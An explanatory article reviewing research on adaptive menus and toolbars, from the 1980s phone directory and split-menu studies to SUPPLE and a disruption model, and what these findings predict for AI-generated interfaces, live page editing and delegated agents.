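# What adaptive interface research predicts about AI systems that reshape users' environments

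## What is an adaptive interface, and what do AI systems add?

An adaptive interface is a user interface that changes by itself to suit the person using it. The software records what someone does, predicts what they will want next and rearranges the controls to match. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have built and tested these interfaces since the 1980s. *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) describes the problem that adaptive interfaces are meant to solve. Programs gain features with every release, most people use a small fraction of them, and people doing similar work tend to use different ones, so no single layout suits everybody.

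AI systems now adapt much more than menus. They compose whole screens, choose which posts and products a user sees, and carry out tasks on a remote computer while the user is away. Older experiments provide plenty of evidence on how people cope when software rearranges their interface, but most of it comes from menus and toolbars, and some of it applies to AI systems much better than the rest.

### Who makes the change

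A pull-down menu lists Open, Save, Share, Print, Rename and Export, in that order, and the person using it mostly wants Print or Export. If the menu never changes, it is static. If only the person can move the two commands to the top, the menu is adaptable ("customizable" is the more familiar word). If the software counts the clicks and moves the commands itself, the menu is adaptive. In a mixed-initiative menu, the person and the software share control. The software might offer to move Export, for example, and the person would accept or refuse. These definitions follow Findlater and McGrenere and depend only on who controls the change, so two menus that look identical can be of different types.

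Microsoft Office 2000 had adaptive menus, which first opened in a short version with only some of the commands. To see the rest, the user hovered for a few seconds or clicked an arrow at the bottom. A command chosen from the long version appeared in the short one the next time, and dropped out again after a period of disuse. Users could not view or correct the usage record that determined these changes, but they could erase it or switch the feature off.

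### What can change, and how well

Moving a command is only one option. Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, laid out the main techniques side by side. Applied to the six-command menu, with Print and Export as the predicted items, they work like this:

| Technique | Print and Export | The other four commands |
|---|---|---|
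| Reordering | Go to the top of the list | Slide down |
| Moving (the original "split menu") | Go above a dividing line | Close up below the line |
| Copying | Appear above the line and also in their usual places | Keep their order and their neighbours |
| Hiding | Stay in a short menu | Vanish until the person opens the full menu |
| Resizing | Grow | Keep their order |
| Highlighting | Take on a colour | Stay as they were |
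| Fading in ("ephemeral adaptation") | Appear at once | Fade in a moment later, in their usual places |

Techniques that move items can save a lot of effort, especially when the command a person wants is several levels deep in menus, but commands may no longer be where the person expects them. Highlighting and fading leave everything in place, but they can only shorten the search, not the distance the hand has to move.

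Copying a command also leaves the original layout in place, so someone who has learned that Print is fourth in the list can ignore the copies and go straight to it. Findlater and Gajos describe this kind of adaptation as elective. When the software moves Print instead, the old place is gone and the adaptation is mandatory. Elective designs do add a small step, because the person has to glance at the copies to find out whether any are useful. The Windows XP Start menu had an elective design, with copies of a few programs on the top level and the full list one step down.

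Three more terms describe how well these techniques perform. Accuracy is how often the item a person wants is among those the system has promoted. If the person opens the menu twenty times and wants Print or Export on fifteen of them, a system that promotes those two items is 75 per cent accurate. Predictability is how easily the person can understand and foresee what the system will do. Stability is how rarely the layout or the set of promoted items changes.

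Findlater and Gajos distinguish predictability from stability with the example of a menu that promotes whatever the person used most recently. Anyone can understand that rule, so the menu is predictable, but the promoted items may change with almost every click. A hypothetical menu that reshuffled once a year by a secret formula would be very stable but unpredictable.

### The 1997 debate

Researchers already disagreed about whether software should do any of this on its own. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated this at two conferences, and excerpts appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997).

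Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can undo it. He wanted screens to show far more, thousands of items if necessary, with good tools for zooming and filtering. One of his examples plotted 4,700 young offenders' cases by age and days until a decision. His team first took some odd lines of dots for a bug, but clicking on them revealed young people from one county who had all been brought in on the same day on the same drugs charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns that people spot in a tenth of a second.

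Shneiderman's better argument was probably that operators under pressure, in cockpits and nuclear control rooms, switch off automation when they cannot tell what it will do, even when it would have helped them. If that is right, users can lose the benefits of an unpredictable system however good its guesses are. He also thought that people take responsibility for results only when they feel in control of the steps.

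Maes contrasted computing in 1997 with computing twenty years earlier, when everything on a computer was where its one user had put it. The screen now gave access to the Web, which nobody had organised and which changed all the time, and most users had no training. She argued that as the load grows, people reach a point where they have to delegate. A better interface would not remove that need, because there are some jobs people do not want to do at all. She would not repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so. Her "software agents" were programs that learn a person's interests, keep running in the background and act without waiting for a command. One of them, Kasbah, would sell a second-hand CD on its owner's behalf, for example by opening at $12 and going no lower than $9.

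Both made concessions. Maes accepted that an agent supplements a good interface but cannot replace it, that people must be able to bypass the agent, and that someone who delegates car repair will never learn about cars, though this did not trouble her. She also said she had kept to applications where mistakes did little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because agents that are always right would be very hard to build. Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point, saying that adaptation was fine "below the table", as when a computer moves data around its disk while the user just saves and retrieves a file.

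By the end, Shneiderman and Maes agreed on a good deal, including that users must understand what an agent does and be able to overrule it. Maes attributed their remaining disagreement to the different problems they worked on, since he dealt with orderly data and professional users while she dealt with the Web and the general public. That seems fair, but Shneiderman's partial concession covers less than it appears to. The disk can rearrange its contents freely because the user always gets the same file back. When software adapts which films or news a person sees, it changes what is in view, and the person has no unadapted version to compare it with.

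Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to join the two approaches in LookOut, a system he presented in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut analysed each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, and on how much stepping in might help or hinder the user, it did nothing, asked them, or filled in a calendar entry for them to correct. When it could not identify the day, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

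### What AI systems change

The modern software most similar to the adaptive menu alters a page that someone is already using. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes DOMSteer, a browser extension that edits a live web page in response to a request for help. It can attach an explanation to a confusing control, relabel a "+" button as "Add Filter", or regroup parts of the layout. Its designers chose not to let it remove anything, so that the page keeps all its functions, and they made the edits reversible.

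In other systems, a model builds a new screen for each request. These screens are called generative interfaces. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT has had a feature named Intelligent UI since October 2026 that can answer a question with a diagram, a side-by-side comparison or a working calculator, and can choose the format itself. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* that Google's custom layouts and interactive tools began to reach the AI summaries in its search results in August.

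Systems differ in how much freedom they give the model. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* distinguishes models that pick from a fixed library of hand-built parts, models that return a structured description of a screen, and models that write the code outright. *A2UI 1.0* (Motwani, 2026) introduces A2UI, Google's open protocol for the second approach, in which the agent describes the screen using only components that the app's developers have registered. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents Poppins, a research system that gives the model more freedom. Poppins observes what is in a person's browser, infers what they are trying to do at that moment and builds a small tool for it within minutes. For a draft of a science fiction story, it built a "Character Emotion Tracker".

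AI systems also change the order in which people see content. Recommender systems, which select and rank items for each user, usually based on past behaviour, are older than the current wave of AI. Firefly, the entertainment recommender from Maes's group, was running at the time of the 1997 debate, and Shneiderman praised its method. YouTube's home page and the feeds of the large social networks now use the same basic idea.

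An assistant also selects which options to show a person. ChatGPT shows product listings inside the conversation, and the agents that OpenAI calls "dots" can search websites for apartments that fit a person's budget and preferences, as OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* explains. The person gets back a shortlist. Verified businesses can also use a hub to connect a product feed and track how often ChatGPT mentions them, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes.

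Dots also do a lot of work that their users never watch. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser, and that plugins give it access to over 4,000 apps. The user sets a goal and defines what the dot may do alone, and the dot keeps working between conversations. Since November, some US subscribers have been able to let a dot pay for things after they review the merchant, items, total and card. This is roughly delegation as Maes described it, although a wrong hotel booking is a more serious mistake than a wrong web page.

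### Which findings carry over

Findlater and Gajos limited their article to menus and toolbars, and expressly excluded systems that adapt information content, such as recommender systems. Anyone who uses this literature to predict the effects of AI has to go beyond that scope at some point.

When an AI system changes the screen itself, a person who returns to a web page or work tool to find a control they have used before is in much the same position as a participant in a menu experiment. Findings about layouts that shift too often, or about commands that people stop noticing, should therefore apply to DOMSteer's rearranged pages without extra assumptions.

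Lam and colleagues argue that generated tools avoid many of the problems of earlier adaptive interfaces. Those problems came from a finite set of functions moving around unpredictably, while Poppins makes new tools and shows the user the objective behind them. They may be right about a tool that someone uses once. But if someone asks for the same budget planner every month and its buttons are in new places each time, the old problem would return. Google Cloud rates the consistency of generative interfaces as "variable" and recommends conventional ones for core workflows and settings.

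Measuring the accuracy of ranked content requires an assumption about people's preferences. In Findlater and McGrenere's experiment, the computer displayed a target, such as "Cider" in the "Drinks" menu, and the participant had to find it. Counting the system's hits and misses was simple because the target existed before the menu opened and did not depend on it. Somebody who opens a video feed usually has no target. Measuring the feed's accuracy means assuming that the person already had a preference, which the ranking either meets or misses, and that the feed did not help create it, but whether this assumption holds is an empirical question.

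The difficulty with shortlists is the options they leave out. The six-command menu always contains the other four commands, and even Office 2000 kept the full list one click away. A shortlist of apartments has no full list behind it, so people who want other options have to search the rest of the Web. Results on elective designs therefore apply to shortlists only if people have some idea that the omitted options exist and can reach them in practice.

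Actions the user doesn't see are the least like adaptive menus. There is no layout to remember, so the findings on stability mostly don't apply. Predictability still matters because people can be right or wrong about what an agent will do next. Shneiderman's point that operators disengage systems they can't predict also still applies. Extending the research to unseen actions requires the further assumption that approval requests and reports of finished work give the user enough information to replace a visible interface. For example, the payment screen for dots shows what the user is about to buy, but OpenAI doesn't include the hotels a dot considered and rejected among the things it lists for review.

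## When do adaptive menus and toolbars help people?

Experiments on adaptive menus and toolbars have produced seemingly contradictory results. People found names faster in an adaptive phone directory than in a fixed one, but menus that reordered themselves slowed people down, and the results of two studies of the same basic design, the split menu, seem to conflict directly. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in how often the menus changed and what the researchers compared them with.

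### A phone directory and a reordering menu

Witten, Greenberg and Cleary (1983), in *Personalizable Directories*, described a menu system for telephone directories that automatically modelled its user to reduce the average number of selections needed to reach an entry. The reduction could be large because the directory had many entries. For example, if each screen offers ten choices, finding one name in a thousand takes three selections, but a name the system has moved to the first screen takes one.

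Greenberg and Witten (1984), in *Adaptive Personalized Interfaces*, found that people were faster with an adaptive directory than with a fixed one. They called the work a pilot study of a highly constrained system and warned that the result would not necessarily generalise. Findlater (2004), in *Comparing Static, Adaptable, and Adaptive Menus*, adds that the task suited adaptation unusually well, because the system needed only a simple model of the user, which stayed fairly stable.

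Mitchell and Shneiderman got a much worse result in *Dynamic versus static menus* (1989). Their 63 participants each did 24 tasks with a menu-driven program. For 12 tasks the menu order was fixed, and for the other 12 the program kept moving the most frequently selected items to the top. In the first set of tasks, people using the moving menus were significantly slower than people using the fixed ones. In the second set, the type of menu made no difference to speed, but 81 per cent of the participants still preferred the fixed menus.

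Moving an item to the top of a single menu saves a short scan down the list, whereas the directory could let people skip whole screens. The two also differed in how many learned habits a change could disrupt. Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006), in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, were surprised that the directory worked at all, since it restructured itself drastically after each adaptation. Their explanation is that it had over a thousand entries, so nobody could build up a strong motor memory for where things were, and the restructuring disrupted few habits.

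A 1987 experiment by Somberg supports the idea that keeping menu items in fixed places helps more as people practice. According to *Split Menus* (Sears and Shneiderman, 1994), Somberg compared menus whose items moved between selections with menus whose items stayed in place. At first, people were fastest when the items were ordered alphabetically or by how likely they were to be selected. After practice, they were fastest with the fixed menus.

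This doesn't fit neatly with Mitchell and Shneiderman's result, where the slowdown came early and then went away. But their fixed menus were alphabetical, and 12 tasks may be too few to memorize positions. Perhaps the people who started with moving menus were slower mainly because they couldn't find items alphabetically, and by the second set of tasks everyone knew the program well enough for this to matter less.

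### Menus that change once

Sears and Shneiderman tried a less disruptive design. They put up to four frequently used items above a dividing line and kept the usual order within each part, so both parts of a font menu, for example, were still alphabetical.

The first test used the font menus of Macintosh computers in ordinary use. Six people shared four machines at the University of Maryland, and eleven people at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had one each. Software recorded selections from the normal alphabetical menus for four weeks. The researchers then rearranged the menus once, according to what people had chosen, and recorded selections for another five weeks.

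At Maryland, where the font menu had 28 items, the average selection time fell from 3.6 to 1.5 seconds (58 per cent) in the word processor MacWrite and from 3.0 to 2.2 seconds (27 per cent) in Microsoft Word. At NASA, where the menus averaged 11 items, it fell from 2.9 to 2.4 seconds (17 per cent). Of the 13 people who answered the question about preference, nine chose the split menu, one chose the alphabetical menu and three had no preference.

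These are large gains for people who in some cases had used the old menus for years, but the figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the change. Sears and Shneiderman excluded the first fifth of the selections after the switch as practice, when people would have been reaching for the old positions. Everyone also used the alphabetical menu first, so some of the improvement could be ordinary practice. The data are also limited to about 500 recorded selections across the two sites.

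Sears and Shneiderman also modelled where the savings come from. They argued that people know where their frequent items are and move straight to them, so the time grows with the logarithm of the item's position. For rare items people read down the list, so the time grows in proportion to the position. Measurements from a laboratory experiment with alphabetical menus gave these equations, in seconds:

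- frequent items: time = 0.948 + 0.199 × log₂(position)
- rare items: time = 1.339 + 0.042 × position

Moving a frequent item from eleventh place to first therefore saves 0.199 × log₂(11), or about 0.7 seconds. But three promoted items and a dividing line push a rare item down by up to four places, which adds about 0.17 seconds to the time needed to select it. The expected benefit of a split menu is the sum of each item's saving or loss, weighted by how often people select that item.

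The experiment had 36 participants, who each made 100 selections from nine 15-item menus. Three favourite items made up 60 per cent of the selections. When the favourites were near the bottom of the alphabetical menu, each selection from it took about a quarter of a second (17 per cent) longer than from the split menu, which is close to what the model predicts. When the favourites were in the middle, the difference was 9 per cent and not statistically significant. When they were near the top, splitting the menu made no significant difference.

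The model has no term for the time people lose while they get used to new positions. That is reasonable for a menu that changes once, but people would lose that time repeatedly with a system that keeps rearranging things.

Sears and Shneiderman also tested a third menu, which listed all items by frequency. Its order stayed fixed, as did the order of the other menus in the experiment. It was slower than the alphabetical menu when the most-used items were near the top of the alphabet, and people ranked it last overall, complaining that the order looked random. Mitchell and Shneiderman's participants may therefore have disliked losing a sensible order as much as having items move.

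### A split menu against a perfect split menu

Ten years later, Findlater and McGrenere tested static, adaptable and adaptive versions of the split menu, each with four places above the line. In the adaptive version, the software filled two places with frequently used items and two with recently used ones. Whenever someone selected an item from below the line, the software moved it above the line and moved another one below.

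The selections came from 20 weeks of an office administrator's Word logs. To stop participants from relying on what they knew about Word, Findlater and McGrenere disguised the commands, so that "New" in the File menu became "Paris" in the Cities menu. Each of the 27 students made 200 selections with one type of menu, took a short break and repeated them before moving on to the next type. Students could customize the adaptable menu only during the break.

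In the second round, the 200 selections took an average of 307 seconds with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. The adaptive menu took 8 per cent longer than the static menu, or about an eighth of a second more per selection. This difference was significant whichever menu people used first. The adaptable menu was significantly faster than the adaptive one except among people who used the adaptable menu first, several of whom never customized it.

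This result is weaker evidence against adaptation than it appears, because the static menu had an advantage that no real menu has. Findlater and McGrenere knew the sequence of selections beforehand and put the four most frequent items in the menu's top section, which they acknowledge would be difficult in practice. The adaptive menu started with the same four items, so most of its changes replaced the best overall set with a worse one, although the places for recent items could help when someone used a command several times in a row.

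The 1994 and 2004 results are compatible because the studies compared split menus with different alternatives. In 1994, a split menu that changed once beat an alphabetical menu. The static menu that beat a constantly changing split menu in 2004 was an ideal version of Sears and Shneiderman's design, a split menu set up with perfect knowledge of which items people would use most.

Findlater and McGrenere's first round allows a fairer comparison, because the adaptable menu began with nothing above the line and so was equivalent to Word's ordinary menus until people customized it. The 200 selections took 411 seconds with the uncustomized menu, 354 with the adaptive menu and 327 with the static one. The adaptive menu was therefore about 14 per cent faster than a normal layout. This probably overstates what people would gain at first, because a real system would not start with the ideal four items.

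The static menu was the fastest, but only four people liked it best. Fifteen preferred the adaptable menu and eight the adaptive menu. Sixteen thought they had been most efficient with the adaptable menu. Fifteen named the adaptive menu the most frustrating and six complained about its inconsistency, but others liked it, and one commented that it is fast "before you know where things are really".

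The times for the adaptable menu exclude customizing, which took 142 seconds on average. Among the 22 people who customized sensibly, the adaptable menu saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive one. At that rate, they would recover the time they spent customizing after five or six rounds of 200 selections, each equivalent to about four weeks of the administrator's work.

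### Copying and moving

All these split menus moved items to the top section. Sears and Shneiderman considered copying the items there instead, but doubted it would help because people seemed to scan the top section first, whatever they were looking for.

Gajos and colleagues tested three adaptive versions of the toolbars in Microsoft Word. One copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left the rest of the interface alone. Another moved buttons from pop-up menus to the main toolbar, shifting the existing buttons to make room. The third turned buttons magenta when it predicted the user would need them.

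In the first experiment, 26 volunteers completed flowcharts, edited a table of quotations and finished a poster about a country, once with each version and once with ordinary Word. The tasks involved so much thinking that the completion times were almost useless for comparing the versions. In the ratings, people scored the copying version significantly higher than ordinary Word. They did not score the moving version significantly higher than Word, but the difference between the copying and moving versions was not significant either. Most participants found the magenta buttons distracting and of little use.

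In the second experiment, participants didn't have to think about which button to press. The computer repeatedly showed a picture of a button, and they had to find and press it. There were only eight participants, all researchers and expert users of Office-style software. They were significantly faster with the copying version than with the unchanging toolbars (p = .003). They were also faster with the moving version, but that difference fell short of the usual .05 threshold for significance (p = .073).

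This experiment is weaker evidence that copying beats moving than people often assume. The two adaptive versions did not differ significantly, and with eight people only a large difference would have shown up. Several participants found moving more convenient, because with copies they had to look for a button in two places. In the first experiment, people had liked having the buttons for their current task together on one toolbar, but this mattered less here, where they were just pressing one button after another.

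Still, the moving version should have had a clear advantage. It moved only buttons from pop-up menus, so it would normally save people more menu openings than the copying version, which also copied buttons that were already visible. Gajos and colleagues think people did well with the copies because the familiar parts of the screen never changed. Some participants who used the moving version said they were disoriented when buttons disappeared from a menu or when the remaining ones shifted to fill the gap.

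People were also faster with both adaptive versions when the software's predictions were more accurate. The researchers arranged the tasks so that the software promoted the right button 30 per cent of the time in one condition and 70 per cent in the other. When a button was available both in its original place and as a copy, people chose the copy 81 per cent of the time in the less accurate condition and 93 per cent in the more accurate one.

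### Fitting the layout to the person once

The clearest success came from SUPPLE, a system that rebuilt the whole layout. *Decision-Theoretic User Interface Generation* (Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock, 2008) summarises six years of work on the system, which generates dialog boxes and similar screens automatically. SUPPLE starts with a description of what the screen must let people do, the device's limits and a record of typical use. It then searches the possible layouts for the one that minimises a chosen measure, such as the time a person is likely to need. This takes less than two seconds, even for complex screens.

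One version, SUPPLE++, fits the layout to people with motor impairments. The person takes a one-time test of pointing and clicking, and the software uses the results to predict how long they would take to use each possible layout. It can resize controls, swap one type for another and rearrange the screen. Afterwards the layout stays the same unless the person asks for a change.

In a study, 11 people with motor impairments strongly preferred these layouts to the manufacturers' defaults, and with them were 26 per cent faster and made 73 per cent fewer errors. One participant controlled a trackball with his chin and typed with a wand attached to his head. He was the slowest of the group on the default screens, but with his own layout he closed nearly half the gap between him and the able-bodied participants.

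The gain was so large partly because the default layouts suited these users badly. A layout designed for people with average hand control leaves much more room for improvement when every click takes effort. SUPPLE resembles today's generative interfaces more than any other older system does, but it gave its users a layout they could learn.

### The conditions for a benefit

The table sets out how often each interface changed and what people used for comparison.

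| Study | What the software changed | How often | Compared with | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg and Witten | Paths through a large directory | Continually | Fixed directory | Faster |
| Mitchell and Shneiderman | Order of menu items | Continually | Fixed order | Slower at first, then equal |
| Sears and Shneiderman, in daily use | Items above the line | Once | Alphabetical menu | 17 to 58% less time |
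| Findlater and McGrenere | Items above the line | Up to every selection | Ideal split menu | 8% more time |
| Gajos and colleagues, copying | Extra toolbar | Continually | Unchanging toolbars | Faster |
| Gajos and colleagues, moving | Main toolbar and pop-up menus | Continually | Unchanging toolbars | Marginally faster |
| SUPPLE++ | Whole layout | Once | Manufacturers' defaults | 26% faster |

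When software rearranges an interface, people can no longer rely on what they learned about where things are. They lose very little if they never learned the locations, as in the phone directory, or if the original items stay where they were, as with the copied buttons. If the layout changes only once, people relearn it once and then keep the benefit, but if a menu keeps moving its items and leaves no copies in the old places, they have to relearn it after each change.

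Frequent change is not harmful in itself. People could ignore the extra toolbar, so its continual changes didn't stop it from helping. People can also benefit from a change to a layout they know well, as the Macintosh users did from a single rearrangement of their font menus.

Gajos and colleagues hypothesized that the two split-menu studies disagreed because their menus changed at different rates. This is plausible, but the two studies can't confirm it because they also used different comparison menus. A proper test would vary only how often the menu changes.

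An adaptive interface also has to save enough effort to be worthwhile. In Sears and Shneiderman's field study, people saved more time on the 28-item menus than on the shorter ones at NASA. In a typical print dialog, the print quality setting is four to six clicks away. SUPPLE can copy it to the front, which saves much more effort than moving a command up three lines. However, the moving toolbar shows that the number of clicks saved is not enough to predict whether people will be faster.

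Because these gains and losses vary from person to person, a system could also check whether its changes are working. In *A self-regulating adaptive system* (1987), Trevellyan and Browne demonstrated software that assessed whether its adaptations were meeting their aims and adjusted itself accordingly. Gajos and colleagues rate Trevellyan and Browne's results as mixed in the slides for their 2006 paper.

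### Reversible help on live web pages

We can check whether these conditions hold for an AI system by looking at DOMSteer, the browser extension that edits web pages when a user asks for help. Hao and colleagues designed it for complicated professional tools, after watching nine newcomers use two such tools and recording 159 moments when someone got stuck. The most common problem, with 40 cases, was not knowing what something on the screen meant. In another 31 cases, people could not find what they wanted.

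When a person first opens the DOMSteer extension on a site, it gathers the site's documentation and a list of the controls on the page. A language model uses these to write 120 help cases, each pairing a likely difficulty with a change to the page. When the person later describes a problem, DOMSteer retrieves the cases that match best, finds the relevant controls on the screen and makes the change. The person can preview the change, keep it or remove it.

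Writing the cases in advance made the responses about 12 times faster than having the model compose each change on request. The quality was only slightly lower. Another model rated the prepared help 8.4 out of 10 and the help composed on request 9.0.

Hao and colleagues then tested DOMSteer with 12 people who had little or no experience of the two tools, one for exploring data and one for building small neural networks. Each person used DOMSteer with one tool and the chat panel of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, with the other. Tasks took an average of 182 seconds with DOMSteer and 242 seconds with the chat panel. People got every task right with DOMSteer and 91.7 per cent right with the chat panel, a difference that was not statistically significant. Atlas's agent, which did the tasks without a person, was faster than either but got only 79.2 per cent right.

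The observations suggest why the chat panel was slower. When participants had to find the most fuel-efficient car in a dataset, the chat assistant usually told them to sort by miles per gallon, which was good advice. But the sort button was a tiny, unlabelled icon, and people had trouble finding it while reading instructions elsewhere on the screen. Some gave up on sorting and picked the best car they could see, without realising that the chart continued further down.

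This result is consistent with the older findings. The participants were new to the tools, so they had few habits to lose, and the help saved them a lot of searching. But nobody in the study used the tools without an assistant. The study shows that help on the page works better than help beside it, but it doesn't show whether people would have done as well with the original page and no help.

DOMSteer, a mixed-initiative system, also made changes only when users asked for them. People who have just asked for a change are unlikely to be startled by it, so we can't learn much from the study about pages that rearrange themselves without being asked.

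DOMSteer also sometimes moves the original items, as Mitchell and Shneiderman's menus did. It leaves them in place when it adds a label or tooltip, but not when it regroups a list of data fields or brings a distant legend next to a graph. DOMSteer's users can undo these moves, which Mitchell and Shneiderman's participants could not do. Hao and colleagues report times only for the whole system, so the times don't show whether the added explanations helped more than the rearrangements. The sessions lasted 30 to 40 minutes, too short to test what happens when someone gets used to a page and returns a week later to find the fields somewhere else.

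## When is a change worth the disruption it causes?

When a command has moved in a familiar menu, people usually look in the old place first and start searching only when it isn't there. Newcomers don't know the old place, so they search from the start. The same rearrangement can therefore delay an expert by several seconds and a newcomer hardly at all. Hui, Partridge and Boutilier (2009), in *A Probabilistic Mental Model for Estimating Disruption*, measured this delay and built a menu that weighed it against the time a move would save.

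### How people get faster

Bailly, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2014), in *Model of Visual Search and Selection Time in Linear Menus*, tracked the eye movements of 21 people as they repeatedly selected items from menus. In the resulting model, a person partly reads down from the top and partly looks straight at where they expect the item to be. At first the direct looks are little better than guesses. They land closer to the item with practice, and most of the improvement comes in the first few selections.

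A 2007 model by Cockburn, Gutwin and Greenberg describes what this practice is worth. It divides the time for a selection into deciding on an item and pointing at it. Hui and colleagues give the decision part as:

- decision time = (1 − e) × novice search time + e × expert decision time

Here e is the person's expertise with that item, from 0 to 1. A novice has to search the menu, which takes time in proportion to the number of items. An expert knows where everything is and only has to decide which item to choose. This decision is faster for items they choose often, and when all options are equally likely, the time it takes grows only with the logarithm of their number. Pointing time depends on the item's distance and size, and is roughly the same for everyone.

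As an invented example, suppose searching a menu takes 2 seconds and an expert decision takes 0.6 seconds. Someone with an expertise of 0.5 would need 1.3 seconds to decide, and someone with 0.9 would need 0.74 seconds.

The model also includes a number for layout stability, from 1 for a menu that never changes to 0 for one that changes constantly, and predicts slower selections as stability falls. One weakness, as Bailly and colleagues point out, is that the model treats a novice's search as random. It therefore attributes the advantage of items near the top entirely to shorter pointing distance, although people who read from the top also find those items sooner.

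### What a move costs

Cockburn's model describes how fast people are at a given level of expertise. To find out what happens when software moves something, Hui and colleagues needed a measure of how firmly a person believes that a command is in a certain place. They represent the belief as a set of probabilities, one for each position in the menu, and define its strength M as:

- M = 1 − (uncertainty about the position ÷ the greatest possible uncertainty)

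Uncertainty here means entropy, the standard measure from information theory. In a menu with 20 positions, a person with no idea where Export is has an M of 0, and a person who is certain has an M of 1. Someone who thinks two positions are equally likely has an M of about 0.77, and someone who thinks ten are equally likely has an M of about 0.23. M measures only how sure the person is. A move can be so disruptive because, just after it, a person with a high M is sure of the wrong position.

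Each time a person uses a command, its strength changes as follows:

- new M = (1 − λ) × old M + λ × C

C is the strength that the person's history with the command would produce by itself, and λ is the learning rate. Hui and colleagues set λ at 0.5 in their simulations. With that rate, if M was 0.3 and C is 0.7, the new M is 0.5. C grows with the logarithm of the number of uses, so early uses add the most. C is also slightly higher if the person often uses neighboring commands, presumably because they see this command on the way to those.

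M shrinks when the person selects something else. The simulations multiplied it by 0.9 each time, which halves it after about seven such selections. That seems fast for a command somebody has used for years. Hui and colleagues chose these rates, but they used an experiment to estimate C and the penalties of moving.

In that experiment, 48 people practised on menus of 20 or 40 items, selecting some items once and others up to 16 times. The researchers then replaced the labels with strings of consonants and asked people three times where each item had been. The more closely the three answers agreed, the higher the M. In a further round of practice, the software moved an item after the person had selected it 1, 4 or 16 times, and the researchers compared the next selection with the one just before the move. The extra time, in seconds, was roughly:

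- moving the item to the top: 2.8M
- swapping it with the item above: 1.4M + 0.2
- hiding it behind a double arrow at the bottom: 6.0M + 2.9

Hiding an item adds by far the most time. It adds 8.3 seconds when M is 0.9, and 2.9 seconds even for someone who had no idea where the item was. Moving an item to the top adds no time for someone who never knew where it was.

The exact coefficients are less reliable than the general pattern. The data were noisy, so Hui and colleagues grouped the strengths into three bands and fitted each line to the averages. The lines explained 80 per cent of the variation in those averages for moving items to the top, 90 per cent for hiding them and only 50 per cent for swapping them. The strengths also came from the earlier memory test, so they describe what each person remembered after similar practice. Nobody measured them for the items that moved.

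To decide whether to make a change, the software calculates the expected saving and the expected disruption. For the saving, it multiplies the pointing time saved on each item that shifts by the probability that the person will want that item, then adds up the results. Items that move down count as negative savings. The disruption is the total extra search time for the items, weighted by the same probabilities. The software then projects both totals over future uses. The saving recurs with every use, but the disruption fades as the person learns the new positions.

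### How long a move takes to pay off

Suppose that software moves a command to the top of a menu, saving the person 0.3 seconds per use, and that the disruption halves with each use, as it did in the simulations. The 0.3-second saving is close to what Sears and Shneiderman's equation for frequent items gives for a move from third place to first.

If the person knew the old position well, with an M of 0.9, the first use after the move takes an extra 2.52 seconds. The extra time halves with each later use and totals about 5 seconds. At 0.3 seconds saved per use, the person has saved time overall by the seventeenth use. If they barely knew the old position, with an M of 0.2, the extra time totals about 1.1 seconds and they have saved time overall by the fourth use.

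The last column of the table shows a bigger saving of 0.7 seconds, which is about what the same equation gives for a move from eleventh place to first.

| Strength of memory (M) | Extra time on first use | Total extra time | Uses to break even, saving 0.3 s | Uses to break even, saving 0.7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 s | 1.1 s | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 s | 2.8 s | 10 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.52 s | 5.0 s | 17 | 8 |

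These results depend heavily on how fast the disruption fades, which nobody measured. If it fell by only a quarter with each use, the person with an M of 0.9 would need 34 uses to break even. If it were halved on the first use, as in Hui and colleagues' formula for long-term disruption, that person would need only nine. The table counts the first use's disruption in full because that is when their participants lost the time.

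Someone who uses a command once every working day takes more than three weeks to reach 17 uses. If the software moves the command back after eight uses, the person has saved 2.4 seconds and lost 5.0. They then have to relearn the old position, with no further savings to make up the loss. If the time lost halves each time, a promotion has to last for about 5.6 × M ÷ (seconds saved per use) uses to be worthwhile. Few promotions would last that long in a menu like Findlater and McGrenere's, which could swap an item out after any selection.

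Moving one item also displaces others. When the third item goes to the top, the first and second each move down a place. Hui and colleagues' equation for swapping gives a rough estimate of the resulting delay, although they fitted it to items that had moved up one place, not down. If the person knows both displaced items well, with an M of 0.9, each adds 1.46 seconds the first time and about 2.9 seconds in total. The total time lost to the move rises from 5.0 to 10.9 seconds, and it takes 37 uses to break even instead of 17.

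That may be too pessimistic, since an item that has moved one place is still almost where the person is looking. The calculation also assumes that the disruption from different items adds up, an assumption Hui and colleagues made for convenience and said still needed checking. But the calculation helps explain why copying a command, which displaces nothing in the original menu, is so much safer than moving it.

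### Menus that take the cost into account

Hui and colleagues first tried their menu on simulated users, who made 50 selections from 20 items. The menu gave disruption more weight for users who minded it more. For users who cared mostly about speed, selections averaged 1,273 milliseconds, plus 50 milliseconds of disruption. A version based only on time savings did worse on both measures, averaging 1,301 milliseconds plus 130 of disruption. It kept moving items whose positions the users already knew well.

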